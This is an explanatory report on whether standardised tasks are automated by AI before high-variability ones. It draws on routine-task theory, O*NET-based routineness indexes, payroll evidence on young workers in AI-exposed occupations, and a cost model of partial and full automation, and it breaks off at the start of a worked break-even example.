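# Standardised and high-variability work as predictors of where AI automation is adopted

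## What the prediction says and what its terms mean

Many economists who study automation expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over standardised work first. A standardised task has much the same inputs, steps and acceptable results each time. For example, an accounts clerk checks whether each invoice agrees with the order it bills for. A high-variability task differs widely from case to case, as when a supplier disputes a payment and the clerk has to find out what went wrong. These economists would therefore expect AI to automate invoice checks early and more or less completely, and the handling of disputes late or only in part.

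Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, tie the forecast to two conditions. Automation is technically feasible when AI can do a task as accurately as the job requires, and economically feasible when automating the task costs less than the labour it saves. They conclude that occupations with standardised, low-complexity tasks are more likely to meet both conditions. Occupations that involve high variability, tacit knowledge (know-how that people cannot fully state as rules) and complex classification (choosing the right answer from very many) remain less attractive targets. The paper contrasts airport security screeners, who repeatedly check bags for a few kinds of suspicious object, with zoologists, who distinguish hundreds of species.

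The prediction is about automation, meaning AI that replaces some or all of the labour in a task, and doesn't cover who uses AI most. Li and colleagues calibrated their model on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They extend it to language models because both show diminishing returns, with each further gain in accuracy costing more than the last. An accounts clerk works mostly with text and numbers, so the forecast for that occupation depends on this extension.

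### Occupations as bundles of tasks

Economists treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, each a unit of work with its own result. Estimates of automation risk differ a good deal depending on whether they assess whole occupations or individual tasks. In 2013 Frey and Osborne used AI researchers' judgements of whether whole occupations could be automated, and put about half of US employment at high risk. In 2016 Arntz and colleagues looked at individual tasks and put the high-risk share across OECD countries at 9%. Both figures appear in a review of such forecasts by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress.

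Most of this research takes its task lists from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, which currently holds 1,016 occupations and 18,838 task statements. Job holders and occupational experts supply much of the data. For the August 2026 release, the department updated the ratings of task importance, relevance and frequency for 205 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

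The accounts clerk falls under O*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an occupation with 1.6 million US employees in 2024. Its profile lists 28 tasks, including matching order forms with invoices, coding documents according to company procedures, preparing payroll and "reconcile or note and report discrepancies found in records". No task statement mentions settling a disputed invoice. The nearest entry is a general work activity, resolving conflicts and negotiating with others, and 31% of respondents meet conflict situations at least once a month but not every week. Estimates of how much of this job AI could take over will therefore tend to leave out disputed invoices if they are based on the 28 task statements, although the forecast treats these disputes as the hardest part to automate.

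The clerk example also shows that a task can meet one condition without meeting the other. Suppose AI can match regular invoices as accurately as a person, who needs two minutes for each. At the occupation's median wage of $24.36 an hour, a firm with 500 invoices a month would save about $400 a month in wages, far too little to pay an engineer to build and maintain a system. A firm with 200,000 invoices a month would save about $160,000.

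Li and colleagues also call a task "standardised" when different firms perform it in the same way, and this gives the small firm a way round the problem. If thousands of firms match invoices in the same way, one supplier can build the system once and sell it to all of them, and $400 a month may well cover the subscription. A task that is uniform only within one firm does not bring this benefit. For example, a company that codes its purchases by its own scheme may find no outside product that fits, even if the task is regular.

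### Exposure, adoption and automation

Exposure is an estimate of how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. In 2023, for instance, Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks by whether a system like ChatGPT could more than double the speed of the work. Adoption is the actual use of AI for a task, in any way. Automation is AI doing all or part of a task in place of a person.

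A clerk can adopt AI for one half of the job while AI automates the other. When a supplier sends an angry email, the clerk pastes it into a chatbot and asks for a draft reply, but still decides whether to pay. This is adoption in the high-variability half. Meanwhile, the firm's AI system matches and posts the regular invoices without supervision, which is automation in the standardised half. (If it posts only the invoices that match and passes the rest to the clerk, the automation is partial.) The clerk will rightly say that AI is most useful for disputes, even though it has replaced more hours of labour in posting. Only the hours replaced bear directly on the forecast by Li and colleagues.

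Exposure scores cannot settle the question either, because they are also forecasts. Epoch AI reviewed the literature up to about 2023 and found that most methods score whether AI could automate a task in principle and neglect cost, incentives and the reorganisation of work. Many do not clearly distinguish full from partial automation. When the reviewers compared the measures by occupation, they found remarkably little agreement.

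### Four properties inside one word

"Standardised" covers at least four properties of a task: how often a worker repeats it, how much the inputs vary, how many answers are possible, and how fully someone could write down the method. A task that is standardised in one of these ways is often standardised in the others, which is why the single word works tolerably well for invoices. But a task can also be standardised in some ways and not others, as rough ratings of five tasks show.

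| Task | Repetition | Variability of inputs | Possible answers | Can someone write the method down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a regular invoice to its order | Very high | Low | Two | Yes |
| Coding a purchase to an account | Very high | Moderate | One for each account code, perhaps hundreds | Mostly |
| Settling a disputed invoice | Low | High | A few: pay, pay part, refuse, ask for a credit note | In part |
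| Inspecting a light truck before driving | High | Low | Two for each of about 20 checks | Yes |
| Identifying an animal's species from a photograph | High | Moderate to high | Several hundred | In part |

The truck and animal examples come from Li and colleagues, who define a task's complexity by the number of separate decisions in it and the number of possible answers to each, then convert the two counts into entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The truck driver makes about 20 decisions, each a choice between "working" and "not working". The zoologist makes one decision, choosing among 500 species in their worked example and 260 in their calibration figures. A zoologist with ten thousand photographs to sort repeats that task ten thousand times. The work is as repetitive as posting invoices, but the number of possible answers makes it among the most complex visual tasks in the economy.

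A clerk handling a disputed invoice, by contrast, has perhaps four outcomes to choose from, but finding the right one may require reading a contract, phoning the warehouse and remembering that this supplier tends to send incomplete orders in December. Counting outcomes would make the dispute look simpler than the photograph, unless the count included every small decision along the way.

This exposes a gap in Li and colleagues' version of the forecast. Their model's inputs are the two counts, the accuracy a task requires, the share of it that is visual, the time it takes and the wage. None of these inputs measures how much cases differ from one another or how much of the method is tacit. Their results can therefore support the part of the prediction about complex classification. Li and colleagues also use variability and tacit knowledge to explain why zoologists' work resists full automation,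 which is plausible, but they did not measure either one.

An older pair of terms from organisation theory fits the missing part better. In 1967 the sociologist Charles Perrow sorted work by how many exceptions it has, meaning cases the usual procedure does not cover, and by how analysable those exceptions are, meaning whether people can work out an answer by known steps. Crowston and Bolici, in *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work*, use the same pair to judge where automation is feasible. In their scheme, regular invoices have few exceptions and clear rules, so they are very easy to automate, and firms have probably done it already. Machine learning, in which a system picks up patterns from examples, can help when exceptions are few but nobody can state the rule, as when an experienced clerk spots a forged invoice by the look of it.

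Tasks with many exceptions but clear rules are hard to automate for a different reason. A clerk who applies the right tax treatment to purchases from forty countries can find the answer to each case in a manual, but an automated system's training examples may not cover every case, and the system has to choose precisely among many actions. Crowston and Bolici expect disputes to be difficult to automate because they combine many exceptions with unclear rules. They also expect difficulty with unstable tasks, whose inputs or rules change over time, which a one-off description of a task does not show.

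### How researchers measure routineness

Much of the evidence on standardised work comes from studies of routine work. In labour economics, a routine task is one that a person or machine can do by following explicit rules, a definition from a 2003 theory by Autor, Levy and Murnane. Researchers have measured routineness in three main ways.

Some measures of standardised work are based on workers' own answers. O*NET's questionnaires cover how important it is to repeat the same tasks, how important it is to be exact, and how much freedom workers have to set their own tasks and priorities. In 2011, Acemoglu and Autor added up the answers to these three questions to make an index of routine cognitive work. Accounts clerks' answers are mixed. According to O*NET, 68% say repeating the same tasks is extremely important and 81% say the same of being exact, but 35% report a lot of freedom over tasks,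 priorities and goals.

Other studies have experts code written task descriptions. *Measuring the Routine and Non-Routine Task Content...* (Mihaylov and Tijdens, 2019) sorts 3,264 tasks from the international classification of occupations into routine cognitive, routine manual, and three types of non-routine work (analytic, interactive and manual). An occupation's score in each category is the share of its tasks assigned to that category. Every task counts equally, regardless of how often it is done or how long it takes. Accounting and bookkeeping clerks score 100% routine cognitive on this measure, whereas the worker survey shows their work as mixed.

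More recent studies have used language models to rate tasks. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimate the number of decisions, the number of possible answers and the visual share for more than 400 tasks, and five researchers reviewed the estimates by hand. Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4 alongside human raters to score exposure, and Epoch AI notes that the two agreed closely. This suggests that people and the model read the scoring guide in the same way, but it is not evidence that automation follows the scores. Li and colleagues measured complexity and Eloundou and colleagues measured possible speed-up, rather than routineness, though later studies may well use all of these scores to rank the same occupations.

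The indexes disagree mainly because they measure different things. Mihaylov and Tijdens compared their scores with Acemoglu and Autor's and found a correlation of 0.70 for non-routine analytic work but only 0.41 for routine cognitive work, the lowest of the five. Some of the disagreement comes from converting American occupation codes into international ones. They trace another part to cases like the dental hygienist, where one index reflects how repetitive the work is and the other reflects whether it can be codified. Some 99% of hygienists say that repeating the same activities is very or extremely important in their job, but in 2019 nobody could program a machine to do the work.

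Measures of routine work disagree more sharply about low-skilled manual jobs. Marcolin and colleagues' 2016 index, based on workers' answers about how far they plan and organise their own work, ranks elementary occupations, the group that includes cleaners and labourers, as the most routine. The expert coding by Mihaylov and Tijdens ranks the same group among the least routine, because it classes nearly 90% of the group's tasks as manual work that machines could not do. The rankings differ because cleaners, for example, have little say over their work, but that work is still hard to automate.

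The expert coding is partly circular as a test of the prediction, because Mihaylov and Tijdens classed a task as routine if existing computer technology could replace it. They therefore classed written translation and approving loan applications as routine, although no two texts or applicants are alike. A finding that routine tasks in this sense can be automated partly reflects how the coders defined them. Their scores can still serve as a forecast of what happened after 2019, provided nobody takes "routine" to mean "standardised".

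Changes to O*NET may help. O*NET reports that its developers proposed in September 2026 to expand its measures of working conditions from 57 to 81, adding some for work design. Researchers at HumRRO, who reviewed measures of AI's impact with a co-author from O*NET, argue that the field should draw more on research into job analysis, which has studied what workers do for much longer than economists have been scoring AI.

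### What would count for and against the prediction

The prediction would be supported if firms handed standardised tasks over to AI sooner and more completely than high-variability tasks with similar wages and volumes. In an accounts office, AI would take over posting first, and the remaining clerks would spend more of their time on disputes. If variability matters because it makes the required accuracy expensive, AI should also make more mistakes on rare and irregular cases than on common ones, and firms that try to automate those cases should end up bringing people back.

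The prediction would be wrong to some degree if firms delegated disputes to AI as fully as posting, or if AI reached the required accuracy on irregular cases at little extra cost. Evidence that people still do standardised tasks years after automating them became possible and profitable would also count against it, because something other than the two conditions, such as liability or undigitised records, would then be determining adoption.

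Heavy use of chatbots by lawyers or programmers is weak evidence for or against the prediction if they still do the task themselves. A low rate of new AI automation in standardised work is also ambiguous. Ordinary software has been posting invoices for decades, and where it has already automated the most regular tasks, fewer remain for AI to automate. A fair test has to start from the tasks that people were still doing when AI arrived.

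Each result should also count as evidence only about the relevant property. If AI comes to sort wildlife photographs without human help, that weakens the claim about many possible answers but does not affect the claim about disputes.

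## Written rules, tacit knowledge and learning from examples

Economists first developed the forecast about standardised work for ordinary computers, before modern AI. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, gave it the form that many later studies use. They wanted to explain why industries that bought more computers also employed more graduates.

### The routine-task theory

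"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) argues that computers follow stored instructions, which must cover every contingency. Programmers can write such instructions for routine tasks like adding columns of figures or monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. They could not do so for tasks like driving through city traffic or reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque, because nobody understood the procedure well enough. The paper therefore predicts that as computing gets cheaper, firms will use machines for routine tasks and keep people on the rest.

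The theory also covers the people who remain. Most products need both kinds of work, so cheap routine work makes the other kind more valuable, as when better search tools improve a lawyer's research. The model behind this is short:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R and L_N are routine and non-routine labour, C is computer capital, and β is the weight of non-routine work in production. The plus sign means that computers and people are interchangeable in routine tasks, which is the model's main assumption. Routine workers therefore can't earn more than the computing that would replace them costs. If β is one half and the price of computing falls by 10%, pay for a unit of routine work also falls by 10%, pay for non-routine work rises by about 11%, and some workers switch to non-routine work. Firms use more routine work than before, but computers do all of the extra.

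To test this, Autor and colleagues matched US government ratings of more than 12,000 detailed occupations with employment data from 1960 to 1998. They first compared 140 industries. If one industry's work was 10 percentage points more routine than another's in 1960, about 13 percentage points more of its workers used a computer by 1997. This comparison measured computer use, not automation, and the routine share accounted for only a tenth of the variation between industries.

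Another result from Autor and colleagues bears more directly on automation. They ranked jobs by how much of each kind of task they involved in 1960, then followed the average worker's position in that ranking. Between 1970 and 1998 the average fell by 8.7 centiles for routine cognitive work and 4.3 for routine manual work. It rose by 6.8 for analytic work and 11.5 for managing and communicating. The shifts were largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest. Those industries showed no such pattern in the 1960s, before computers could have mattered much. Autor and colleagues estimate that their model explains 60% of the shift in demand towards graduates from 1970 to 1998.

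The measures are crude, however. The researchers used a rating of finger dexterity to measure routine manual work. When they replaced their chosen ratings with broader composites, the link between computers and declining routine cognitive work was statistically significant only in the 1990s.

### Knowing more than we can tell

Autor and colleagues took their account of non-routine work from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was driving, a skill that schooling in the theory of the motor car cannot replace. A programmer who asks a good driver for the rules of driving will get an incomplete answer.

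This protected two very different groups of workers from rule-based software. Cleaners and repairers work in spaces that differ every time, and machines lacked the vision and dexterity to cope. Engineers and managers have to solve new problems and win people over, which no programmer could reduce to steps. Automation instead removed clerical work, data entry and bookkeeping from the middle of the pay scale, according to IZA World of Labor's *How is new technology changing job design?*

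Firms could sometimes get round the problem by changing the task. A machine can fit a windscreen on an assembly line because the factory controls where everything is. Cash machines took over much of the bank teller's work even though they could not verify a signature. So firms standardise some work in order to automate it, and when a firm leaves variable work to people, it may not have found it worthwhile to make that work uniform.

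### Learning from examples

The routine-task theory assumes that a machine can do a task only if someone can state the method. Autor and colleagues presented this as a limit of the computers of their day and mentioned that pattern-recognition software was under development. Machine learning has since removed the limit for many tasks.

People can name the animal in a photograph at a glance, but they cannot turn their method into rules for a computer, which receives only a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. A rule such as "cats have pointed ears" is useless until the program has found the ears, and it fails when the cat turns its head.

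Engineers instead collect many photographs that people have already labelled. The program, usually a neural network (a long chain of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers), guesses a label for each one. The training procedure compares the guess with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. After many rounds, the engineers test the program on photographs that were not in the training set. The labellers pass on their knowledge of what a cat looks like through examples, without anyone writing it down.

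ImageNet, a public contest with 1,000 categories, measured progress in image recognition. A program could give five labels for each photograph and was marked correct if one of them was right. People scored 94.9%. The best programs had passed that by 2017 and reached 98.8% by January 2021, while the cost of training one fell from $1,100 to $7, as IZA World of Labor reports. The contest favoured programs because it had a closed list of answers and a settled label for each picture.

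So the questions are now whether there are enough recorded examples and whether someone can judge the result, rather than whether anyone can write the method down. An accounts office can train a system to spot forged invoices if it has thousands of past invoices marked genuine or forged. Its files on disputes are less useful because they show what the firm paid but seldom whether it was right to pay.

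Language models learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, so a firm no longer needs thousands of its own examples for each task. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) lists this material as "text, code, procedures, corrected drafts, logged decisions". Corrected drafts preserve an editor's judgement, which the editor could probably not put into rules. Similarly, a customer-support tool that learns from recorded chats can pass the best agents' habits on to newer ones.

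Learning from examples weakens the link between standardised work and automation. Translation is high-variability work, but translated documents are plentiful, and a reader of both languages can tell a good translation from a bad one. A standardised task that leaves no record, such as folding hospital linen, gives a learning system much less to learn from. If technical feasibility were the only condition, AI might well automate some high-variability work before some standardised work. Standardised tasks still have the advantage that repetition produces examples, though mostly of regular cases. A firm with 200,000 invoices a month has plenty of regular ones and very few with any particular irregularity.

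### Know-how that nobody records

One objection is that much tacit knowledge is never recorded as examples. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, mention the surgeon who learns to tell when tissue tension is wrong and the caseworker who learns which clients need closer follow-up.

The obstacle differs from case to case. The surgeon's knowledge comes through touch, so a system would need instruments to record it. The caseworker's decisions leave a record, but the results may take years to appear, and nobody finds out what a different decision would have led to. The accounts clerk remembers that a supplier sends incomplete orders in December, but nobody has recorded that fact. Missing context of this last kind is common and also limits how far businesses can use AI.

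del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of the literature, sort tasks in a way that fits these obstacles better than "routine" does. They ask how much knowledge a task takes, how clear its goal is, how far it depends on other tasks and how much context it needs. An unclear goal makes the result hard to judge, and context is often the part that nobody wrote down.

The strength of the reply depends on whether these gaps will last. Firms can start recording what their clerks know, and once AI does part of a job, people's corrections become examples too. But recording costs money, and it pays off only if the same kind of case recurs often enough. Standardisation therefore still affects whether automation is worth the cost, even where AI no longer needs rules.

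### An index built on Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that tasks which are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. A common explanation is that evolution had a very long time to perfect seeing and moving, and little time for mathematics. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, used this idea to score about 19,000 O*NET tasks. Three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave each task 0, 1 or 2 on four factors, with 2 always meaning easier to automate. Schaal's instructions to the models included these examples:

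| Factor | Example that scores 0 | Example that scores 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How much trained professionals differ in performance | Routine blood draws | Devising algorithmic trading strategies |
| How much digital data on the task exists | Adjusting machinery by feel and sound | Debugging software |
| How little tacit knowledge the task takes | Inspecting event venues against a customer's requirements | Typing paper forms into spreadsheets |
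| How small the human brain's advantage is | Repairing household plumbing | Writing software documentation |

An occupation's score is the average of the four factors, with core tasks given double weight. Management, science and engineering are the most exposed fields, and maintenance, agriculture and construction are the least. Online merchants and logistics analysts are near the top, and riggers and power-line installers are at the bottom. The index rises with routine cognitive work and falls with routine manual work, so it matches the 2003 theory for office work but not for factory work.

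Tacit knowledge does little to lower a task's score. A task that scores 0 on this factor because it takes years of seniority, but 2 on the other three, still averages 1.5 out of 2. Schaal's instructions also define tacit knowledge by the education, training and seniority a task requires. This mixes what people learn from books with what they learn by practice, so a task may count as tacit mainly because it needs a degree. The factor for differences in performance is also easy to misread, because it measures how much workers differ from one another, not how much cases vary.

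Schaal's scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but agreement between raters is not evidence about automation itself. Schaal intends the index to measure how automatable tasks are in principle, regardless of what current systems can do, so it can only be tested over the coming years.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Employment records offer an indirect test of whether AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed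 occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but calculated them differently, so they are not directly comparable with the 19%.

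Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for codified knowledge and complements the tacit knowledge that comes with experience. They scored occupations for both and found that employment grew more slowly among the youngest workers where codified knowledge mattered most, and faster among older workers where tacit knowledge mattered most. The codified result is no longer significant once they control for the share of graduates in each occupation, but the tacit result holds. They do not make clear how they built the scores, because the main text describes a measure based on required education and work experience, while the appendix describes a language model that rated 7,514 job titles.

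Even if the result is right, work that relies on codified knowledge is not necessarily standardised. The appendix's rating guide counts law, medicine and programming as codified knowledge, and all three involve plenty of high-variability work. In an accounts office, the codified tasks happen to be the standardised ones, because the guide rates processing information as codified and resolving conflicts as tacit.

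The falls in employment are concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, which is a stronger sign of automation than ordinary use is. But exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations. The table shows employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

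| Held constant | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Scope for remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Education is the most serious alternative explanation. Controlling for it cuts the estimate by about half or more, and of the four figures that include this control, only the −9.1 is even weakly significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may work through education, since it is best at what degree courses teach, so the control may remove part of the real effect. Their data cannot be used to tell whether this is so. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were falling back before ChatGPT was released. Young workers in the most exposed occupations have lost roughly 30 points since mid-2020,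 but about 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

The gap is also much smaller outside the ADP payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large national survey, it was 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, though. The within-firm estimates have also weakened. With the same method, the estimated fall for the most exposed fifth shrank from about 11% in the August 2025 version to about 5% in the August 2026 version and is no longer significant. The estimate for the next fifth held up, at about 12%.

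Other researchers find smaller effects. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in US graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with either earlier summers or older graduates and young people without degrees. This does not quite contradict the payroll result, because a graduate who takes a job in a less exposed occupation counts as employed in their data but is missing from the exposed occupation in ADP's payroll data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the measured effects in Denmark are below 1%.

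Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested the same idea with US wages. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5% more pay in highly exposed occupations. Afterwards this premium fell by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations, as expected if AI lowers the market value of codified knowledge. The premium for a further year of experience rose by 0.26 points for people three years into their careers, but fell by 0.12 points for those with 25 years. If tacit knowledge simply protected workers, the premium should not have fallen for the most experienced. The researchers suggest that some experience consists of know-how tied to older methods, which loses its value when the methods change. They also had to measure experience as years since leaving education, which counts time out of work as experience.

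## A cost model of when automating a task pays

Repetitive work gives a learning system plenty of examples, but a firm gains from this only if the system costs less than the labour it saves. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small bakery. Five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking whether ingredients have gone off. A camera and a trained vision system might do this, but the bakery would save only about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. The bakery has too little of this work to reach the minimum viable scale, the amount at which a system's average cost per task falls to that of an equally capable person.

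That model had two outcomes: a firm automates a task or it doesn't. Li and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, add a third, partial automation. One member of both teams, Martin Fleming, told an MIT conference in 2026 that full automation suits relatively few tasks and that partial automation is "pervasive", as Krass reports in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*

### The two costs a firm compares

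A firm that uses only people pays for their time:

Cost with people only = w × τ × Y

Here w is the hourly wage, τ (tau) is the time one decision takes and Y is the number of decisions. If a biologist on $30 an hour takes one minute per photograph to name the animals in 10,000 photographs, the task costs $5,000.

With AI, the firm pays for the labour that remains and for the system:

Cost with AI = [(1 − δ) + δ × (1 − r)] × w × τ × Y + κ

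κ (kappa) is the cost of building and running the system. δ (delta) is the share of the task that AI could do at all, which in this model means the part that relies on sight. A truck driver who inspects a vehicle also listens to the engine and feels the tyres, so δ is 0.8 in one of Li and colleagues' examples. The last term, r, is the labour substitution ratio, the share of human time on the automatable part that AI saves.

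Suppose a task costs $5,000 in wages, δ is 0.8 and r is 0.5. People still do the 20% that AI cannot do and half of the other 80%, which costs $3,000 in wages. AI saves $2,000, so adopting it pays if the system costs less than that. In general, the saving is δ × r × the wage bill.

Li and colleagues use "full automation" for any case where r is 1, even if δ is below 1 and people still do the non-visual part. The share that can be automated is smaller still across a whole job. Radiologists spend a minority of their time on diagnosis and the rest on work such as talking to patients and colleagues, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, so a perfect image reader would leave most of their job in place.

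### Entropy as a measure of uncertainty

To estimate r, Li and colleagues need to measure human and AI work on the same scale. They use entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone looks at the case. When all possible answers are equally likely, entropy is the natural logarithm of their number. For two answers it is ln 2, or 0.69, and for 500 answers it is ln 500, or 6.21.

The logarithm matters because each yes-or-no question can at best halve the number of remaining answers. One question settles a choice between two answers, and nine are enough for 500, since 2⁹ is 512. A choice among 500 species therefore contains about nine times as much uncertainty as a choice between "working" and "not working", rather than 250 times.

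When some answers are more likely than others, the formula for entropy is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each answer and Σ means the sum over all answers. If 99 bags in 100 are harmless, the entropy of "harmless or suspicious" is only 0.06, because a screener who waved every bag through would rarely be wrong. But entropy doesn't measure how serious those rare mistakes are.

A second quantity, cross-entropy loss, measures how much uncertainty remains after the AI has examined a case. The AI gives each possible answer a probability, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer. Engineers average this over many cases. If the AI gave the right answer a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11. At 50%, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two options, it is 0.69. At 1% it is 4.61, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

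### The labour substitution ratio

The ratio compares the uncertainty that AI removes with the uncertainty that someone has to remove for the work to be good enough:

r = (task entropy − AI loss) / (task entropy − required loss), with a maximum of 1

The required loss depends on how accurately people now do the task. Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 people who knew the occupations, asked them for the typical error rate in each task, and converted the answers into losses.

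Suppose a photograph could show any of 500 equally likely species, so the uncertainty starts at ln 500, or 6.21, and the job requires a loss of 0.2. If the AI narrows the choice to five equally likely species, the loss is ln 5, or 1.61. The AI has removed 4.60 of the required 6.01 units, so r is 0.77. The biologist does the remaining 23% by choosing among the five. If the AI reached 0.2 by itself, r would be 1 and nobody would need to look at the photograph.

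Tasks with many decisions are also harder to automate because each decision has to be more accurate. If a firm accepts a mistake in 5% of vehicle inspections and each inspection has 20 checks, each check can go wrong only about 0.25% of the time. Li and colleagues also assume that the firm needs a separate system for each check, so it pays for data and computing 20 times over. A task can therefore be expensive to automate even if every decision in it is simple.

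### Why accuracy gets more expensive

The system's cost, κ, covers engineering, training data, and computing for both training and daily use. Li and colleagues treat the engineering cost as the same for every task. The cost of data and training depends on how accurate the system has to be.

To find out how accuracy depends on those inputs, they fine-tuned an image-recognition network called a Swin Transformer, which means that they took a network with general training and trained it further on particular tasks. They first trained it on 500 categories of photograph from ImageNet and kept 500 others for the new tasks. Then they varied three things:

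- the number of possible answers (classes): 2, 10, 100 or 500
- the number of training photographs per class, in five steps from 13 to 1,300
- the size of the network, in four steps from 7,300 to 87.8 million adjustable numbers (parameters)

This gave 80 settings, with 50 observations of each. They fitted the results to a formula of a kind common in AI research:

AI loss = e^k × (α/D^a + β/T^b + σ/M^c + G)

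D is the number of training examples, T the number of training steps and M the size of the network. The other letters are constants that Li and colleagues estimated, and most of them change with the number of classes. The formula accounted for 96% of the variation in results they had not used to fit it.

Accuracy gets more expensive as it rises because the inputs are in the denominators, raised to small powers. For a task with two classes, the power on training steps, b, is about 0.4, so each halving of the part of the loss that comes from too little training takes nearly six times as many steps as the one before. The labour saved by each further unit of accuracy stays the same.

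The cost of training data also differs between tasks. Li and colleagues assume that each labelled example costs as much as paying eight workers to judge it. If a worker paid $2,400 a year for a task makes 12,000 judgements a year, each judgement costs 20 cents, each labelled example costs $1.60 and a set of 25,000 examples costs $40,000. If the worker makes only 240 longer judgements for the same pay, the set costs $2 million, and the model assumes that the firm replaces it six times a year. This favours standardised work, because training data costs less for tasks that people repeat often and quickly.

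### How much labour simple and complex tasks save

Li and colleagues used the fitted formula to calculate r for two sizes of system. The small one has 250,000 parameters and is trained on 25,000 examples for 200,000 steps. The medium one has 5 million parameters and is trained on 100,000 examples for 1 million steps.

| Possible answers | Labour saved, small system | Labour saved, medium system |
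|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 86.6% | 96.0% |
| 10 | 86.0% | 96.1% |
| 50 | 77.1% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 69.5% | 89.4% |
| 500 | 35.1% | 75.1% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 63.6% |

The comparison between tasks with 2 and 500 possible answers supports the prediction about complex classification. A small system saves four fifths of the labour on the two-way choice and about a third on the 500-way choice. The medium system takes 100 times as much training computation (five times the steps on a network 20 times the size), and raises the saving by 11 percentage points on the simple task and 40 on the complex one. A firm can therefore stop at a small system for a simple task, but has to spend heavily to get a good return on a complex one.

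However, the saving rises between two and about ten answers before it falls. Li and colleagues explain that extra answers make the problem harder for the AI but also give people more work that AI could save, and the second effect is slightly larger at first. They say most tasks have fewer than about ten answers, and among these the number of answers does little to distinguish easy targets for automation from hard ones.

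These percentages are also calculated, not measured by timing workers. The published constants reproduce them to within about one point only if the required loss is close to zero, which assumes a worker who never makes mistakes. Real workers do make mistakes. If they are right 95% of the time, Li and colleagues' conversion gives a required loss of roughly 0.24. The small system's loss on the two-way choice is about 0.14, so it would already outperform the workers and r would be 100%. On the 500-way choice, r would rise only from 35% to about 37%. With a realistic standard, the gap between simple and complex tasks is therefore wider than the table suggests.

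The formula can give impossible results outside the range of the experiment. G is negative, so with enough data and a large enough network the calculated loss falls below zero. Li and colleagues present the formula as a description of the range they tested, and 1,000 answers is beyond it.

### Choosing between no, partial and full automation

The firm picks the accuracy that gives the largest saving after paying for the system. Up to the required accuracy, each unit of uncertainty the AI removes saves the same amount in wages, but each unit costs more to remove than the last. If removing the last unit needed to reach that accuracy still saves more than it costs, the firm should automate fully. If the cost of another unit exceeds the saving before then, the firm should stop there and leave the rest to people. If no level of accuracy saves enough to cover the fixed cost as well, the firm should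 use people alone.

The same task can end in all three ways, as these invented figures show. Workers earn $80,000 a year and spend 3% of their time on the task, so it costs the firm $2,400 a year per worker. The firm can buy a system that saves 60% of this labour for $200,000 a year, one that saves 80% for $300,000, or one that saves all of it for $700,000. The table shows what the firm gains or loses each year.

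| Workers | Wage bill for the task | 60% system | 80% system | Full system | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $120,000 | −$128,000 | −$204,000 | −$580,000 | No automation |
| 500 | $1.2 million | $520,000 | $660,000 | $500,000 | Partial |
| 2,000 | $4.8 million | $2.68 million | $3.54 million | $4.1 million | Full |

For the firm with 500 workers, the last 20% of the labour is worth $240,000 a year and costs another $400,000 to automate. For the firm with 2,000 workers, it is worth $960,000 a year. The task is the same in both firms, so a firm's decision to automate only part of a task is weak evidence that the task is difficult, because a medium-sized firm may have too little labour to save for full automation to pay.

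### A worked break-even example

The same arithmetic gives the smallest number of workers for whom a system pays:

Workers needed = yearly cost of the system / (pay × share of time on the task × r)

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any study. Pay is $80,000, the task accounts for 3% of that pay, and AI could in principle do the whole task (δ = 1).

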